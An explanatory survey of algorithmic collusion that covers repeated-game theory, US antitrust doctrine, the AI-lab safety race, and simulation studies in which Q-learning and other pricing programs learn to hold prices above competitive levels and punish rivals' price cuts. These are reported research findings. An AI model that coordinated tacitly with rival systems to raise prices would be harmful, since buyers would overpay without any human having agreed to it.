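# Algorithmic Collusion, and How to Tell Harmful from Beneficial Coordination Among AI Firms

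## What are collusion, antitrust law and a safety race?

Collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level by making it unprofitable for any of them to undercut the others. It is called algorithmic collusion when the sellers let computer programs set their prices. Economists developed the theory of collusion with human managers in mind. The newer concern is that a program that learns prices by trial and error, or one built on a large language model, may end up colluding without being instructed to and without exchanging messages with its rival. Buyers then pay more, and it is unclear whether antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, offers them a remedy.

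Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete hard, which may push each to take less care over safety than it thinks it should. They could cooperate on safety, for instance by sharing test results or agreeing to delay a release. But that would be coordination between competitors, which courts and enforcement agencies have long regarded with suspicion. Both algorithmic collusion and the safety race involve the same simple game theory, which is easiest to learn from the example of prices.

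### Price competition between two sellers

If two sellers of an identical good have the same cost per unit and one charges more than that cost, the other can win every customer by charging slightly less. They therefore undercut each other until price equals cost. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts from this case.

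Most products differ a little, so a price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model of such a market. A seller's sales are a − b × (its own price) + d × (the rival's price), where b is larger than d, and each unit costs c to supply. If each seller picks the price that maximizes its profit in the current period, given the other's price, both charge (a + bc)/(2b − d), which is above cost. This price, called the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, is the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, (a + (b − d)c)/(2(b − d)).

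Suppose a = 10, b = 2, d = 1 and c = 1. The competitive benchmark is then 4 and the monopoly price is 5.50. If the firms all raise their prices from 4 to 5.50, each firm's profit rises from 18 to 20.25, while its sales fall from 6 units to 4.5. Any price above 4 is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) explains why the firms don't simply charge 5.50 by reducing their choice to two prices. Each cell of the table lists firm I's profit first.

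| | Firm II: low price | Firm II: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I: low price** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm I: high price** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If firm II prices low, firm I earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. If firm II prices high, firm I earns 6 by pricing low and 4 by pricing high. Firm I therefore earns more by pricing low either way. Firm II faces the same payoffs, so both price low and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both priced high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

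### Why repetition can keep prices high

Shops set prices repeatedly, so each can base its next price on what the other just did. The simplest such strategy, which economists call grim trigger, is to charge a high price until someone undercuts it, then charge the competitive price forever.

Whether it works depends on how much the firms care about later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Write π_C for a firm's profit per period when both collude, π_D for its profit in the period when it undercuts, and π_N for its profit under competition. Colluding forever is worth π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + …, which sums to π_C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth π_D now and π_N in every later period, or π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

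δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N).

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. With Harrington's profits, the threshold is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 1/2. A firm with δ = 0.9 gets 40 from colluding and 24 from undercutting, so it keeps its price up. A firm with δ = 0.3 gets about 5.7 from colluding and 6.9 from undercutting, so it undercuts.

A threshold of one half is easy to meet. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if δ reflects only interest, it equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. Collusion between two firms would then break down only if the interest rate between one price change and the next exceeded 100 percent, and many online sellers change prices daily. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. When firms sell an identical good, each of n colluding firms gets 1/n of the profit, while a firm that undercuts the others takes all of it for one period. The threshold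 therefore rises to 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three firms and nine tenths for ten.

Punishment must be severe enough to deter undercutting, and the firms must be willing to carry it out. They will be willing to return to competitive prices, since each firm is then doing the best it can against the other. The punishment need not last forever. Harrington describes a rule under which both firms price low for one period after a deviation and then return to the high price. With the profits in his table, this is slightly too mild, because a firm that undercuts gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, so any firm that discounts the future at all will undercut. Two periods of punishment are enough once δ reaches about 0.62.

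This does not mean that collusion will happen, because pricing low in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach. Human managers have often settled on one by talking to each other. Experiments are needed to show how learning programs might do so without talking.

### The economist's collusion and the lawyer's agreement

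Harrington defines collusion, in the economic sense, as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone are not collusion. If firms persuade a government to impose a minimum price, buyers pay too much, but the firms have not colluded, because no firm's restraint depends on how it expects its rivals to respond. He compares collusion to a self-enforcing contract. No court enforces it, so complying has to be in each firm's own interest at every moment.

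American lawyers look for an agreement instead. In practice, judges ask how the firms came to understand each other, and plaintiffs rarely win without evidence that the firms communicated, even though court decisions describe agreement with phrases that sound close to the economist's idea, such as "a meeting of minds". A cartel, a group of rivals that agree to raise prices, limit output or divide a market, meets both definitions. Tacit collusion, in which rivals watch and respond to each other's moves without agreeing or communicating, meets only the economist's. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a case about cigarette prices, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

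Judges have not defended this gap as good for buyers. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in a 1988 opinion that such pricing is undesirable but that a workable remedy is close to impossible to devise, because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Collusion is also hard to prove. In Harrington's example, when the wholesale price of petrol goes up, every station raises its price at about the same time, which from outside can look just like one station inviting the others to collude and the others accepting. The strategy that would tell the two apart is in the managers' heads. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion among people do not apply to programs, and that existing law can reach tacit collusion by programs.

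### Section 1 and the people who enforce it

The agreement requirement comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act bars only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would forbid most commerce. The Federal Trade Commission's guide to the statutes gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which in a sense restrains trade between them.

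Courts judge what is unreasonable in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they treat certain kinds of agreement as illegal without considering any justification. The FTC lists plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids as examples. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. An agreement among AI firms to hold back a model could count as an output restriction.

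Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. In *Ohio v. Amex* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition and thereby consumers. The defendant must then offer a competitive justification, such as a better product. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. The choice between the two rules often decides a case, because a firm under the per se rule cannot offer such a justification.

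Several enforcers can bring a case over the same conduct. The Department of Justice and the FTC can both bring federal civil cases, though the FTC does so under its own statute, which also covers conduct that violates the Sherman Act. Of the two, only the Department of Justice can bring criminal cases, and it usually does so only for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. A corporation can be fined up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were very large, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, or enforce their own state's antitrust law.

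Private plaintiffs can sue too, and according to the FTC, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. A plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, or three times the loss, so buyers who overpaid by $50 million would recover $150 million. The defendant also pays the plaintiff's lawyers. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that Congress set the award this high to give private parties a reason to take on costly litigation. A company considering a joint project with a rival therefore still risks being sued, even if one federal agency responds favorably.

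### The safety race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, applied the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Their definition of responsible development includes testing a system for safety while building it, delaying its release until the tests are satisfactory, and dropping a project that cannot meet the standard. This takes money and time. In most industries a company gets something in return, because customers pay more for safe products and liability law and regulation make unsafe ones costly.

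They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may measure that safety badly. Much of the damage may be third-party harm, which falls on people who neither buy nor sell the product. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

Competition then makes things worse if coming first is worth more than coming second. If one developer cuts its testing to move faster, its chance of winning rises and the others' chances fall, so they have reason to cut their testing too. Once all have done so, their chances are roughly what they were before, but their systems are more dangerous. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who similarly complained that a lab may sincerely want to be careful, but others can cut corners to catch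 up, so all of them speed up. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they generally do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug makers bear more of the cost of a failure.

Their model asks when a developer should take care, given a probability p that its rival will. Let a be its payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Taking care pays when

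p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

With the profits from the pricing table, a = 4, b = 1, c = 6 and d = 2, the condition becomes 3p + 1 > 4p + 2, which no probability satisfies, so trust alone can't make care the better choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If liability or lost customers cut the payoff from being the only careless developer from 6 to 3, the condition becomes 3p + 1 > p + 2, and taking care is the better choice whenever the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. This is why Askell and colleagues want to work on payoffs and trust together. Besides higher trust, they list four changes that help: a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse outcome when everyone is careless.

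The model has limitations, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, though late entrants have done better in many industries. It also treats care as all or nothing. Repetition should help developers cooperate just as it helps sellers collude, but if progress is very fast, the race may be closer to a game played once. In the earlier condition, a developer who expects the next breakthrough to settle the race has a very large π_D and little to lose later. Developers may also find it hard to tell whether a rival is keeping its word, because skipped safety tests, unlike prices, usually aren't public.

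Askell and colleagues say that AI developers could cooperate on safety by holding to a common level of care and still compete for research and customers. They also note that the public often benefits when firms fail to cooperate. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, who would all be better off if it stopped, but consumers mostly gain from it. When firms pollute or neglect safety, the public loses along with them. So society wants sellers to keep competing on price and AI developers to cooperate on safety, even though the two situations can have identical payoff tables, because the tables record only what the firms earn and leave out the effects on everyone else.

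Section 1 does not draw the line there either, because it requires an agreement. Two shops can keep prices high by watching each other's posted prices, and under current doctrine this is legal if they never communicate. AI developers who cannot see each other's testing would probably have to talk, make promises and check that they were kept in order to coordinate, which would give a plaintiff the agreement needed for a case.

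## How do self-learning pricing programs arrive at high prices?

In simulated markets, pricing programs can reach prices above the competitive level through trial and error alone. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program tries actions, observes the rewards and updates its estimate of each action's long-run payoff in each situation. It gradually favors the actions with the highest estimates. The program starts with no information about demand or its rival, and is instructed only to maximize its own profit.

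### How Q-learning chooses a price

The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every price it may charge. In the standard pricing experiment, the state s is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period, and the action a is the price the program charges now. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and then charging the price with the highest estimate in every later period. The table must be finite, so the researcher allows only a fixed grid of prices. With 15 prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

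In each period the program finds the row for the current state, charges a price, and observes its profit π and the new state s′. It then revises the one entry it has just used:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

The square brackets contain a new estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the highest entry in the new state's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

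Suppose a program can charge only a low or a high price, with the profits from Harrington's prisoner's dilemma. Let α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose both sellers charged the high price last period. The program's entries for this state are 30 for the high price and 32 for the low price, so it charges the low price. The rival charges the high price again, and the program earns 6. Suppose the best entry for the new state is only 25, because the rival has often answered low prices with low prices. The fresh estimate is then 6 + 0.9 × 25 = 28.5, and the entry for the low price becomes 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 28.5 = 31.65. The estimated value of undercutting has fallen even though it just earned the largest profit in the game. If the other entries stayed the same, the low-price entry would drop below 30 after nine such updates, and the program would then keep its price high.

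A program that always charged the price that looked best might never discover a better one, so each program sometimes picks a price at random. The probability of a random pick, ε, shrinks over time according to ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. With β = 0.000004, the program picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because that rival never punishes a price cut. The programs can settle on high prices only once both mostly follow their tables.

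When a single program learns in an unchanging environment, Q-learning is guaranteed under mild conditions to find the best policy. The guarantee fails when two programs learn at once, because each one's best price shifts as the other learns. Economists therefore have to run the programs to see what prices they reach.

### Two programs in a simulated market

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell slightly different products, each at a cost of 1 per unit, and set their prices at the same moment. Firm 1's sales, as a share of all potential customers, are

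q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

and firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and the 15 allowed prices run from 1.43 to 1.97. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, who repeated the experiment, put the competitive benchmark at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925.

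Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods depending on how long the programs kept experimenting.

They measured the result by the profit gain Δ, the share of the distance between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms capture. Averaged over the sessions for each combination, it lay between 70 and 90 percent. The authors then looked more closely at one combination, α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where the average was 85 percent. Among the sessions in which both programs settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78. The demand formula gives each firm a profit of 0.323 at that price, compared with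 0.223 at the competitive benchmark and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, so

Δ = (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223) ≈ 0.87.

Buyers pay about 21 percent more than under competition, and each firm earns about 45 percent more.

The programs reached high prices in many different ways. Both programs charged the same price every period in only 28 percent of sessions. They settled on two different prices in another 37 percent, and in the rest they moved through a repeating cycle, usually of two periods. In about half of the sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2 percent.

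In separate tests, the researchers also removed the programs' memory and reduced the weight placed on later profits, since collusion cannot last without both. Programs with no memory of past prices ended up close to the competitive outcome. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, Δ fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the grid, which does not contain the exact competitive price. This roughly matches theory, which predicts that grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price in this market only if the discount factor is above about 0.4. However, Δ rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

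### What happens after a forced price cut

The programs might have kept their prices high only because they had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The table shows the average prices for pairs that had settled on 1.78, where one program was forced to cut to 1.58. The profits are calculated from the demand formula.

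| Period | Price of the program that cuts | Price of the other program | Profit of the program that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.25 |
| 3 onward | climbs back | climbs back | recovers |

The cut raises profit by 0.03 in period 1 and lowers it by about 0.07 in period 2. Profits then stay below normal until prices have recovered, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the program that cut its price loses 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. The cut is unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

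The authors interpret the other program's response as punishment, mainly because it removes the gain from undercutting. They also note that after a small forced cut to 1.74, both programs drop their prices to about 1.55 in the next period, far below the cut. If the programs were only drifting back to their usual prices, they would have no obvious reason to move further away first. Across the different learning rates and values of β, harsher responses were also correlated with higher profit gains, with a coefficient of 0.76.

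The pattern differs from grim trigger, a strategy that answers any price cut with a permanent price war. Grim trigger never appeared in the experiments. Programs that experiment at random would eventually set off such a war by accident, so only strategies that return to high prices can survive the learning phase. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same drop and recovery in almost all of their 1,024 pairs of programs, but they dispute that it is a punishment.

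### More firms, unequal costs and random demand

As theory predicts, Δ fell as the number of firms rose, from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Part of the decline occurred because the programs learned less well as the table grew from 3,375 entries to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000. When three programs had more time to experiment, Δ rose to about 75 percent.

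A lower Δ does not necessarily mean less harm, because adding firms also changes the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates that with four firms the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05, with profits per firm of 0.08 and 0.20. A Δ of 56 percent would raise each firm's profit by about 80 percent over the competitive level, compared with about 44 percent for two firms at a Δ of 85 percent. Firms also have more to gain from undercutting. One that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price earns 0.34 instead of 0.20.

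Differences in cost between firms mattered fairly little for Calvano and colleagues' programs, although economists usually expect them to make collusion difficult, because the firms have to settle how to divide the gains as well as how high to price. When one firm's cost was half the other's, Δ was still 76 percent, and when it was a quarter, Δ was 71 percent. The less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the gain. To maximize joint profit, it would have had to sell less and leave more of the market to its rival, which had no way to pay it for doing so.

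Random shifts in demand, which the programs could not see before setting their prices, lowered Δ to 80 percent when moderate and 70 percent when larger. Δ fell further, to below 60 percent, when a firm joined and left the market at random. Punishments then became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases. The programs were therefore least able to keep prices high in the situation that most resembles an ordinary market with newcomers, although prices stayed well above the competitive benchmark.

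### Firms that move in turn

Real sellers rarely change prices at the same instant. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) studies two Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices, so each price stays in place while the rival responds. The goods are identical and production costs nothing. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, selling 1 − p units at price p, and the two split those sales if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is 0.5. Each program observes only its rival's current price, so with seven allowed prices its Q-table has 49 entries.

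In 667 of 1,000 runs, the programs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and in 241 of those they charged the monopoly price. Klein repeated the forced price cut on these 241 runs. The cut set off a downward spiral of prices, and the program that had made it lost more profit than it had gained. After a few periods, one program jumped straight back to the monopoly price. The return looks gradual on a graph of the averages only because the jump came at different times in different runs.

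With 25 allowed prices, the programs rarely reached an equilibrium. Instead they went through Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Such cycles are common at petrol stations. A program near the bottom of a cycle earns almost nothing, so it loses little by raising its price, and it profits later from the higher prices. In each run of Klein's simulations, one program made all the costly price increases, and its rival earned more.

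Cycles complicate the choice of benchmark because prices may cycle even when fairly competitive sellers take turns setting them. On the seven-price grid, the most competitive cycle Klein considers goes from 4/6 to 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0, then back up to 4/6. The seller that jumps to 4/6 sells nothing at first because its rival is still charging 0. Over the five periods of the cycle, the industry earns 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, or about 0.061 per firm per period. Klein used this figure as the benchmark instead of the near-zero profit of the one-shot equilibrium. The programs' average profits stayed above it even when their prices cycled, so prices can be supracompetitive without becoming stable.

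### When the programs cannot see what the rival did

If collusion depends on watching a rival, hiding the rival's behavior might prevent collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the same team as the 2020 experiment, tests this. Two firms, each run by a program, choose how much to produce, and the market price equals a demand level minus their total output. The demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each program sees only the last market price. Suppose a firm made 80 units and the price was 130. Its rival may also have made 80 units while demand was low, or it may have cheated by making 100 while demand was high.

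The profit gain, Δ, was 76 percent, compared with 80 percent when the programs faced the same random demand but could see each other's output. Competitive profit is 10,000 per firm and monopoly profit is 11,250, so a Δ of 76 percent adds only about 950 to each firm's profit, or less than 10 percent. With much larger swings in demand, Δ was 72 percent, compared with 84 percent when the programs could see each other's output.

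The learned strategies used the market price as a signal. After a low price, a program on average produced more, which punished the rival if it had cheated. The increase was small enough for the price to recover a little in the next period, so the next response was milder and the price war gradually ended. A program with a memory of only one period cannot count how long a punishment has lasted, but the price indicates how far the war has faded. The programs also started price wars when demand was low by chance. Otherwise, a firm could have cheated without punishment whenever weak demand might have explained the low price.

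If a regulator kept rivals' individual decisions out of the data that pricing programs receive, this kind of coordination would become somewhat less profitable but, on this evidence, would not stop.

### Learning time and newer algorithms

All of these are simulations of small, stable markets with two to four sellers, usually running the same algorithm with the same settings. Demand follows a fixed formula for hundreds of thousands of periods. Calvano and colleagues added complications one at a time, so they did not show what would happen with several at once. Klein calls his experiment a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm prices with Q-learning alone.

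The most obvious difficulty is how long the programs take to learn. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs with settings in the middle of the tested range needed 850,000 periods on average. That is 97 years if prices change every hour, and about eight if they change every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to the firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their programs in a simulation before using them. But this training transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. As the programs adapted, it rose almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

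A faster algorithm might reach high prices sooner. Frick tested soft actor-critic programs in the same two-firm market. These programs use one neural network to estimate the value of any price in any state and another to choose the price. After each period they update their estimates for similar prices as well as the one they charged, and they need no price grid. Over 100 runs of about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly, Δ ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent.

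It is harder to say how much of this was collusion. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of Frick's tests, although when it was profitable, the gain was usually 1 percent or less. Price cuts had been unprofitable slightly more often, in 41 percent of tests, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Frick notes that firms charging random prices from the allowed range would reach a Δ of about 40 percent, more than the trained programs averaged. The experiment shows that neural networks can learn to punish price cuts within a more plausible time, but they do so unreliably, and the average profit gain by itself is weak evidence of coordination.

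Some newer algorithms reach high prices without any punishment. Frick reports that proximal policy optimization (PPO), another method based on neural networks, passed a Δ of 80 percent in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. But in simulations for *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that PPO moved toward the competitive outcome, both when the goods were identical and when they differed. The results may differ because Bichler and colleagues ran their markets for up to ten million periods, while Frick's figure comes from very early in training.

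Bichler and colleagues also paired seven learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every combination in a market for identical goods. When both programs used the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which favors prices that might still turn out to be the best, they kept the price near the maximum allowed. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended close to the competitive price, but pairings of algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took 600,000 periods to get there. Buyers could therefore overpay for a long time even if prices eventually become competitive.

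The number of prices a program can choose from also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at two million periods and gave Q-learning programs more and more prices to choose from. With 15 prices, the average price was 64 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. It fell to 33 percent with 50 prices and 23 percent with 200. Calvano and colleagues, however, had found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices. Measuring profits instead of prices explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from how long the programs trained and how quickly they stopped experimenting, both of which firms would control in a real market.

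## Is what they learn collusion or a failure to learn?

Two pricing programs may keep their prices high because each has learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut, or because neither has discovered that a price cut would be profitable. Buyers see the same price in both cases, but only the first is collusion as economists define it. Calvano and colleagues forced their programs to cut prices to tell the two apart, but critics doubt that learning programs usually learn to retaliate.

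### Too little exploration

To learn that undercutting is profitable, a program has to try a lower price while its rival charges a high one. If it cuts back on random prices too soon, it may settle on a high price because its estimates of the profit from lower prices are out of date. Abada and Lambin argued from simulations that seemingly collusive prices can arise this way, a claim reflected in the title of *Collusion by Mistake*, by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), Abada and Lambin's programs kept too little information about the past to punish a rival. They reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited, but not when they had full computational capacity.

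Calvano and colleagues' results are some evidence against a failure to learn. Their programs lost almost nothing by not playing a best response, and would have lost much more if they had overlooked a profitable price cut. Their programs without memory set near-competitive prices, which also fits the idea that retaliation kept prices up. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, giving the program far more practice with each entry.

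Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel objected in *Artificial Collusion* to the slow learning, and also argued that the results depend too much on the programs' settings. They concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies (quoted in Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that finer price grids lower prices supports the objection about settings. The objection about speed holds for programs that must learn to punish, but programs that never learn to punish can reach high prices much sooner.

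### Learning from prices the program did not charge

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) removed every means of punishment. Their two programs had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profits. The firms sold identical goods at a cost of 2 per unit and could choose among 100 prices up to 10. The firm with the lower price made the whole sale, and they split it if their prices were equal. The monopoly price was therefore 10, and the competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13, because the price grid allowed two equilibria.

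The researchers varied only what a program learned from each period. In asynchronous learning, the usual Q-learning method, the program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. In synchronous learning, it also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given what its rival charged, and updates all its estimates. A third version uses only the rule that a higher price never sells more. If the program sold half a unit at 8, it would have sold at least half a unit at 7 and at most half a unit at 9, so it corrects any estimate that contradicts this. The table gives firm 1's final prices over 100 runs of each version.

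| Learning rule | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous, with exact profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Synchronous, knowing only that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The asynchronous programs were making a costly mistake. At a shared price of 8.34, each earned about 3.2 per period, but either could have earned about 6.2 by charging 8.24, one step less. They missed this because their estimates of the profit from charging 8.24 had fallen too low. Every estimate started between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so that the programs would try many prices. Suppose each program's estimate for 8.24 started at 15, and its rival happened to charge less each time it tried that price. Each attempt cut the estimate by a tenth, so after 15 attempts it was about 3.1. If both programs then happened to charge 8.34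 and earned 3.2, neither had a reason to try 8.24 again.

All the asynchronous runs had settled after 4,600 periods, which is about six months of hourly price changes. The synchronous programs needed only about 105 periods.

In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) tested whether more exploration would correct the mistake. They let asynchronous programs experiment at random for twice as long as the originals had taken to settle, but prices fell only to a limited extent. Adding competitors helped more. With five firms, the programs showed little tendency to settle above the competitive price. The paper also gave programs a memory and made them value future profits, as in the 2020 experiment. Synchronous learning then also led to prices above the competitive level, though much lower ones than asynchronous learning did. Part of the increase under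 synchronous learning came from the prospect of lower profits after a price cut. Comparing these programs with the ones that had no memory, Asker and colleagues concluded that much of the gap between final and competitive prices was unrelated to punishment. The same program can therefore learn some retaliation and still overlook profitable price cuts.

They also doubt that a firm would use a purely asynchronous program, since even a simple shopkeeper understands that one day's sales are evidence of demand at other prices. But full synchronous learning requires the rival's price and a good model of demand, which many sellers lack. Newer evidence confirms that this information matters. When Bichler and colleagues simulated markets for identical goods, pairs of programs that both used the rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods.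 When only one program did this, the median time was 50,000 periods. One of these pairs still had a price almost halfway between cost and the maximum after ten million periods, so a single well-informed seller does not guarantee competition.

### How two programs' mistakes become linked

Asker and colleagues' programs got stuck at one price. Programs that keep experimenting can instead return repeatedly to high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains the reason mathematically and calls it spontaneous coupling.

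Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, both get $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Q-learning programs with no memory of past moves nevertheless contributed most of the time when g was high.

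Suppose both programs estimate that contributing earns more than keeping their money. Occasionally one keeps its money at random and earns $3.80, so its estimate for keeping rises until it exceeds its estimate for contributing. That program now keeps its money every period. The other earns only $1.80 from contributing and soon switches too. Both then earn $2, and because they now update the estimate for keeping in almost every period, it drops quickly. They rarely update the estimate for contributing, which still reflects the time when both contributed. Soon the estimate for contributing is the higher one for both programs, and the cycle begins again. Each program experiments independently, but their estimates move together, so neither spends long enough contributing alone to learn how little that earns.

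More experimentation can break the link. If a program picks at random with probability ε, Banchio and Mantegazza show that coupling can last only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8 the limit is two thirds, while researchers typically set ε at 0.1 or lower. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation and assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, though simulations without that assumption show similar cycles. A more practical fix is to update every estimate equally fast. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs that do this learn the dominant strategy in any game that has one, as long as all players keep experimenting a little. They also prove that in Asker and colleagues' market such programs can settle only on one of the two competitive prices.

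Two copies of the same algorithm can also synchronize their experiments. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe Hansen, Misra and Pai's finding that two identical programs with no randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on what happens when it alone charges less. This probably explains why pairs of UCB programs stayed near the maximum price in Bichler and colleagues' markets.

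Banchio and Mantegazza consider coupling a form of collusion because, from outside, a market with coupling looks just like one whose firms occasionally punish each other. It is not collusion by Harrington's definition, since the programs' return to low prices is not designed to deter anyone.

### High prices from programs that make no mistake

Two lines of theory suggest that high prices without threats do not come only from mistakes, so better software may not remove them. Both treat installing a pricing program as a commitment, because it ties the firm for a while to a rule that its rival can observe and respond to.

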